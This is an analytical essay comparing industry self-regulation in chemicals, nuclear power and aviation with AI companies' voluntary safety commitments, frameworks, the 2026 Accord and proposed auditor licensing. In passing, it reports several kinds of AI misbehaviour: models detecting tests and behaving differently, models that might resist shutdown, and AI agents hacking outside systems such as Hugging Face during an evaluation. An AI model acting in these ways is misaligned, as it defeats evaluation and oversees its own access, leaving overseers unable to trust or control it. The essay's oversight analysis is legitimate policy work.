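*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses a model to argue that companies can forestall a law by showing some restraint in advance. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it, and a campaign is less worthwhile once the problem has shrunk. The paper also found that companies cut releases of toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew. It measured the threat by the membership of conservation groups, which is a rough guide because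 those members can also hurt a company through boycotts or bad publicity.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the people companies would need to dissuade to avoid strict rules. Modest voluntary environmental programs made them less inclined to seek such rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

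In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued instead that industries often want regulation and get it written for their own benefit, which is called regulatory capture. For example, the US Interior Department's formal regulations for offshore oil drilling included many standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobby group. Industry officials later admitted that these standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. When the well blew out in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement.

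Forestalling predicts no law, while capture predicts a weak one. Both outcomes occurred to some extent in privacy, since Congress never passed a general law and many states passed laws built on the opt-outs that companies already offered.

### A worked example

Suppose a law would cost each company in an industry 100, and a voluntary program costs each member 5. If no company joins, the law has a 60% chance of passing. If every company joins, the chance falls to 20%, with each member contributing equally to the drop. The program benefits the industry as a whole, because each company pays 5 to reduce the law's expected cost to it from 60 to 20.

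But each company decides for itself, and it gains only what its own membership adds:

| Companies | Chance of a law, from none joining to all joining | One company saves | It pays | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% to 20% | 6.7 | 5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60% to 20% | 0.04 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 10% to 3% | 1.2 | 5 | No |

With six companies, the number that signed the Accord, one company's membership lowers the chance of a law by 6.7 percentage points, which is worth 6.7 to that company. With a thousand, it lowers the chance by 0.04 points, so the company does better by staying out and hoping that the others join, which economists call free-riding. With these numbers, joining stops being worthwhile for a company once there are more than eight.

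In the last row, the threat of a law has faded. The six companies would still gain if they all stayed in the program, since each would pay 5 to save 7. But any one company saves only 1.2 by staying, so it leaves. The program can collapse without any company becoming less honest, and this is roughly what happened to the Network Advertising Initiative after 2000.

Real companies also differ in size. In the first two cases, a company whose membership accounts for more than an eighth of the fall should join no matter how many other companies there are. This may partly explain why the busiest websites posted policies and bought seals while smaller ones did not.

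The example also omits customers, who may prefer a company they trust, and sanctions, which could change the result. A penalty of 4 for leaving would keep all six companies in the weakened program. Liability could work either way, because a court may hold a company to its industry's standards, but the FTC can also enforce a published promise. Some managers are sincerely worried about the harm and would pay the 5 anyway.

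The example's most important omission is cheating, since it assumes that members do what they promised. A company that joins on paper and spends only 1 comes out ahead even when the threat is weak, because it still saves 1.2. A program can therefore keep its members even if they do little of what they promised. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, called moral hazard, along with free-riding and adverse selection, which Edelman found among TRUSTe's customers.

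### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careless companies also harmed the careful ones. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thinks cannot control themselves.

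The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership from 1989. The code included more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. For instance, a company had to work on reducing its waste, but could meet that requirement by using less office paper. Members graded themselves every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

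In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program polluted less. They used mandatory federal emissions reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They scored each plant by comparing its emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

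In 1990 the members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more for their size and type. Over the next six years they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. The slower pace was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership didn't help. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but mainly non-members sped up their improvement after 1990, perhaps because the program drew critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

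The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, put the reduction at 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. Accidents and pollution probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

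King and Lenox thought the program needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who could find out what a company was doing and had no stake in what they found. The association made outside audits compulsory starting in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect of the audits on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

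The auditors' job probably explains this. According to the 2013 conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and the standard set no limit on emissions. PwC had checked Facebook's privacy controls in much the same way.

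King later became more favourable to Responsible Care. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, he reported that members were now more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and that the program had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern. Barnett and King found that the program lessened the damage that one member's troubles did to the rest of the industry. These benefits to the companies help explain why the program has lasted. In 2025 the American Chemistry Council reported in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* that nearly 1,200 member facilities were under outside audit.

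### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked three decades later, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors and all 26 were members.

Every two years, about twenty INPO inspectors studied each site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from other utilities. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training, deliberately avoiding checklists. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose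 plant had earned a 4 had to explain himself on the spot, and a plant that earned a 5 had to shut down.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged higher premiums for sites with poor grades. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO. In terms of the worked example, the insurer's rules made leaving worse than staying for every company.

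Besides the insurer, plant owners faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported trouble at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and kept up the pressure, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and cites the argument that this self-regulation depends on a standing threat of stricter rules.

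Over thirty years the industry cut automatic emergency shutdowns considerably and reduced its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of the 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO because every operator belonged, so nobody could compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

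In September 2026 the NRC proposed overhauling its licensing and oversight rules, following an executive order to encourage new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The change may soon test the regulator's role in self-regulation. If INPO's authority comes largely from the NRC, a more lenient NRC would also weaken INPO.

### Aviation, and two programs without a regulator

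Airlines and aircraft makers had an even plainer reason to take safety seriously, because people who are afraid to fly don't buy tickets. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were ten to twenty times as many flights but only four or five major accidents a year, so the risk per flight had fallen roughly thirtyfold or more. Better aircraft and stricter federal rules must account for much of the improvement. But in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) consider industry consortia key to the better safety record in both aviation and nuclear power.

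The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets some engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf, because it cannot hire enough experts. This arrangement can fail badly. The FAA had left much of the safety review of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Self-regulation has done worst where the government stepped back altogether. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program in 2008, after Bear Stearns failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons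 of it.

### Is voluntary practice a first step towards law?

Defenders of voluntary commitments often reply that good law starts with them. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to early airlines, whose associations adopted technical standards that later became the basis of federal rules. A voluntary practice shows legislators what is feasible and what it costs, which they would otherwise have to guess. It can also have legal force before any statute passes. Courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies do, so a practice that most of an industry follows can count against a company that ignores it.

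Some fields have regulated themselves in earnest. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health then made their recommendations a condition of funding, according to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. In chemicals, government rules covered 13% of the original activities in Responsible Care, the industry's code, in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to Vidovic and colleagues. That doesn't prove the code led to the rules, since the Bhopal disaster could have prompted both.

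The rules that follow can also be weaker than the voluntary practice. After synthetic DNA companies agreed on standards for screening orders, the US health department issued guidance that Loke found weaker than either of the industry's two standards. California's 2003 law on website privacy policies copied what most large companies were already doing. Voluntary practice gives legislators a tested model, but usually only of measures that companies were willing to take.

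This argument is also in tension with the experiments on voluntary programs. A program that every company joins is the best evidence that a rule would be workable, but it is also the kind that most reduces people's support for a rule. If everyone has joined and nothing has gone wrong, legislators have little reason to pass one. Wildeford accepts that companies can drop their commitments whenever they like, and that competition pushes them to do so. He also notes that aviation had decades to turn its practices into law.

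### Where it has worked

Several conditions recur in the cases where self-regulation has worked, or at least got going:

- **A lasting threat of something worse.** The NRC could close plants, and the biologists at Asilomar wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, reached a similar view from the history of films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline booking systems. They think self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government rules may work best.
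- **Few companies, with none left outside.** INPO had 26 utilities to watch in 2010, and Loke notes that four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA.
- **Harm that comes back to the companies.** Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator, and a crash hurts every airline. A website could usually sell its visitors' addresses unnoticed.
- **Inspectors who look at conduct and can make it costly.** INPO's grades affected premiums and careers. Responsible Care's audits checked management systems, and they made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents.
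- **A checking body that can afford experts and does no lobbying.** INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010 and paid industry salaries. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought the American Petroleum Institute could not do the same job for oil, because it had spent years opposing stricter safety rules.
- **Gatekeepers who can refuse to deal with a company.** The nuclear insurer did this for INPO. Scientific journals have sometimes done it for biology, and large drug companies pressed DNA makers to screen their customers.

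Loke's cases show when companies and scientists start to regulate themselves, but starting is easier than doing it well, and six cases is a small sample. INPO is the strongest success, but it had nearly all of these advantages at once, so its history doesn't show which ones it needed. Responsible Care offers a partial answer. It had a shared reputation to protect and an association that included most of the big companies, but without real penalties, these were not enough to make members cut pollution faster than their competitors.

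## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

AI has one of the advantages that helped the nuclear operators, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But no inspector has INPO's power to raise their costs or end an executive's career. Instead the companies have published promises, much as websites posted privacy policies. Since 2023 these promises have taken four forms:

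| Promise | Who made it | Who checks | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Nobody | None |
| Safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company for itself | The company, sometimes with outside testers | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Mostly the companies | None |
| The Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

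### Eight promises to the Biden White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that they and outsiders would attack the models to find dangerous abilities. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would reward outsiders for reporting security flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

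Nvidia, IBM and six others joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The commitments remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

The promises covered less than they seemed to, because a company could sign and have no obligations until it built a more powerful model. For the first seven companies, the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

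Linda Griffin, head of public policy at Mozilla, called the result a "handshake agreement". In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023), she objected that it had no penalties or watchdog, and that academics and civil society groups had hardly been involved. She compared the moment to the early internet, but thought Washington's lawmakers had shown foresight then and deferred to companies only later. On privacy, however, officials were already deferring to companies at the FTC's first workshop in 1995.

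### What the scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the record of all sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments. For example, they turned the promise to research societal risks into four questions about whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. This kept the rubric faithful to what companies had signed, but it also kept some of the vagueness, since "empower" can mean many things.

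A company scored one on a question if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if the documents gave too little evidence or the researchers found none. The researchers used an AI search tool to widen the search, then read the hundreds of documents themselves. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its score by deciding what to publish.

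OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions. Apple came last with 13%, or about four questions, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. On six of the eight promises, at least one company earned full marks, and on five at least one earned nothing.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. The FTC similarly found in 2000 that the busiest websites did much better than a random sample. Large companies have more staff to document their practices and face more scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much of their lead reflects better conduct.

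The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% on the three questions about it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

Some of those zeros are probably unfair. A few signatories largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect. Others may protect their weights well but say little about it, because disclosing security details can help attackers. The 17% therefore shows how little companies disclosed, but outsiders can't tell from it how safe the weights are. Websites' security notices were no better a guide to their actual security.

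A high score can mislead too, because the method gives credit for a documented practice whether or not the company follows it. The FTC's website surveys did the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits and point out that only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, included a promise to publish, so a company might have kept the other seven without disclosing it.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for instance, began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in April 2023, three months before it promised to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway. They also recommend that commitments state a specific goal, name the evidence that would show a company had met it, and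 fit the work each signatory does.

### Seoul and a date to meet

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the big American developers, China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Four more signed later, including Nvidia. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

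On paper this went much further than the White House commitments. Every company was also to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must add specified safeguards before releasing it.

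Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, just as anyone could check whether a website had a privacy policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. All twelve were Seoul signatories, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. xAI published only a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

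It was harder to decide whether a company had followed its framework. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, several weeks before publishing the first report on the model's safety tests. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. Nobody had the job of ruling on the dispute, and nothing further happened to Google under the commitments.

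*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the companies' voluntary commitments. Rost considers these commitments the weakest design of the six, but also the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement. He also notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This is a problem for safety frameworks, because a safeguard that depends on a bad test result does nothing if the model passes a test it should have failed.

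### Revising the promise

A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and revisions have both added and removed protections. Google's framework began to cover models that might manipulate people or resist being shut down in September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, although it said it would announce any such change.

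Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had gone further than its competitors in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, was the first of the frameworks. It sorted models into safety levels, each with required safeguards, and committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up, regardless of what other companies did.

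In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. This is good evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does. However, about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer required protection against theft of model weights by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle them.

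In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its new policy separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if its own leaders judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

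Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved less conclusive than it had hoped in 2023, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not followed with rules of their own. A single company might also be unable to put in place the safeguards meant for the most dangerous models. Anthropic argued that if the most careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

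The argument is economically reasonable. A company that pauses bears the whole loss, while everyone shares any safety benefit, so the incentive to free-ride is much stronger for a pause than for a modest program fee. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of competitors only matters when competitors are pressing ahead, and that was when the company withdrew it. Revising a policy openly is also defensible, since the alternative may be to break it quietly.

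In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's dangers, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Center reported in its newsletter that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause. They could agree more easily that its reputation for safety no longer matched its conduct.

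DoubleClick had also rewritten its privacy policy before trying to link names to browsing records, and the FTC closed its inquiry without bringing a case. Similarly, an AI company that changes its safety framework before acting breaks no promise. California has tried to close part of this gap with a 2025 law that lets the state seek penalties from large developers that do not follow their own frameworks, but developers can still revise those frameworks.

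### One page and six signatures

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the term President Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the day he signed the accord. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not. Trump posted the text, one page plus a page of signatures, on his social media site that evening.

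*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, looking especially at risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

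The signatories promised, in broad terms, "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Their most specific promise was to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models had done something similar. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

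The Accord is more useful than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it names people whose job is to check. But all four layers report to the company's own directors. They do not include the public reporting that companies promised in 2023, which gave Wang and colleagues much of the material they scored. The companies promised to fix the problems they found, but unlike the Seoul commitments, none of the layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

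Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Accord created no new legal requirements for the force to enforce. On the day of the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

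The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Clinton and Gore's 1997 promise to reevaluate self-regulation was firmer, though it set no date.

Those involved disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that he considered the job done. Outside experts also disagreed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, and that companies need some of that room to improve safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and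 an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The FTC might offer a legal remedy, since it can act against companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises. This is the one penalty that voluntary commitments have regularly carried, but vague promises are harder to enforce. GeoCities had made its members a specific promise, and it would be much harder to prove that an AI company's controls were not "robust". A company that promised an outside auditor and never hired one would be an easier target, though the FTC would still have to show that the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them.

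The six companies signed the Accord only in late September 2026, so it is too early to say whether they have kept it. Rugaber and colleagues noted that companies were already taking some of its measures or had promised them before. For example, OpenAI had put a board committee in charge of safety in 2024.

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Companies have most visibly kept the promises that required little of them or were useful to them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week of promising the White House to share information. Rewards for reporting flaws are a cheap way to find them. Red-teaming helps a company avoid embarrassment, and a published safety report reassures business customers. A safety framework takes more work to write than a privacy policy, but it is still only a document, and most of the leading American developers had one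 by early 2025.

This is close to what happened on the web, where notice spread much faster than access or security. A company could give notice by posting a page of text, but to provide access it had to build a system that could find a customer's records and show them only to that customer, and hardly any customers asked for access. Limits on data collection would have cost companies revenue. The nearest equivalent in AI is a pause in training, because it stops a company from doing what it earns money from.

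Security fits the pattern less neatly because AI companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights, which cost a great deal to produce and which competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. But protection against well-funded thieves is expensive and slows down the researchers who need the weights every day. A company therefore has reason to protect its weights well enough for its own purposes, which may be less than the public needs if the stolen model is dangerous. Similarly, a website company that lost its customers' data bore only part of the harm.

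Some companies have also made sacrifices for safety. Anthropic accepted extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But politicians and reporters were watching closely at the time, and caution can be good for business under that kind of pressure. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had not published those warnings, so a survey of public documents would have missed them.

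## Will AI auditors repeat the problem of the seals?

The Accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December 2026 its six signatories met the White House's Super Intelligence Force and agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

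### What the dates leave out

The companies agreed to hire auditors, but their pledges are still voluntary and set no date for an audit to finish. Oddly, a company must choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor would check. Since each company writes its own standards, there may be six sets, and one company's auditor could pass what another's would fail.

It is also unclear what the controls are for. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not get into technical systems unexpectedly. Nobody has fully defined those areas yet, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. The companies did not promise to publish the auditors'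 findings, and they face no penalty for missing a deadline.

The deadlines are still useful because a reporter can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, provided the company names the auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

### The seal and the auditor compared

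| | TRUSTe's privacy seal | The Accord's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Presumably the company |
| Who picks the checker | The company | The company |
| Who writes the standard | TRUSTe, along with the company's own privacy policy | Each company |
| What the checker sees | The website, a self-assessment and planted records | Not settled |
| What the public sees | A badge and some complaint figures | No commitment |
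| Who can act | TRUSTe, and the FTC over false claims | The company's board, and the FTC over false claims |

On these terms the Accord's auditor is no more independent than TRUSTe was, and TRUSTe at least had one set of rules for all its customers.

Facebook's privacy assessor is a closer comparison, since it was a professional firm that checked controls the company had described. The FTC required official approval of that assessor and set a schedule for its reports. The Accord does neither, so it is weaker on paper than the arrangement under which Facebook's assessor missed Cambridge Analytica.

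An audit can be reliable even when the audited company pays for it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like accounting firms, whose clients also pay them. But accountants work to common standards, and investors can sue them. Congress created a board to inspect them in 2002, after Enron's auditor had approved the company's misleading accounts. NTIA's *Independent evaluations*, a 2024 US government report, raised the possibility of holding AI auditors liable for false assurance, but the Accord does not mention such liability.

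### How outside evaluators work now

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. AI auditing is also a young field, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described efforts to check AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

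Outside evaluators also do different jobs under the same name. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, explains that some use their own methods to check a developer's safety conclusions. Others supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, which the Forum says has less to do with evaluating safety claims. A company can therefore truthfully report that outsiders worked on a model even if no outsider has checked its conclusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) recommends matching an assessor's independence to the purpose of the assessment and having assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The version matters because a company can change a model after the test.

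The most revealing recent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and published a report, even though the subject was embarrassing for OpenAI. No privacy seal program ever published a comparable report about a customer.

But the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and METR relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Investigators need AI to read this much material, and the best models for the job probably belong to the companies under investigation. OpenAI's help did not stop METR from publishing, but a company that dislikes the results of one inquiry can offer fewer credits or less access for the next.

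Evaluators differ in how much they depend on good relations with AI developers. In a discussion below *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a reader worried about assessors who do. Someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group, agreed that the tension was concerning but said Redwood was mostly not in that position, because being shut out by the companies would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Evaluators that can do without access may therefore be the most independent, but they are also likely to see less.

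Independence can't solve the measurement problem either. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and people disagree about which risks matter most. TRUSTe could have found out whether a company sold addresses by looking hard enough, but an honest AI auditor with full access could still pass a dangerous model, particularly one that detects it is being tested.

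### Licensing the checkers

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), two of the three federal AI bills under discussion in December 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, rely on independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that assess AI companies. A related California bill, SB 813, which the legislature passed at the end of August, would have the state certify such organisations by January 2028.

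The clearest account of how this might work is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July text would create two checks:

- Every large developer would hire an outsider each year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.
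- The very largest developers, with revenues over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

The annual audit resembles TRUSTe's method of checking a company against its own promises, although the government would set minimum requirements for the framework. The verifier's job goes further, because a company that followed a bad framework perfectly could still fail.

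According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Companies would also have to publish a redacted version of the annual audit.

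The Commerce Department would revoke a verifier's licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company did not make. Under this rule a verifier would protect itself by reporting problems, whereas TRUSTe's fees rewarded it for approving companies.

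Supporters also like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

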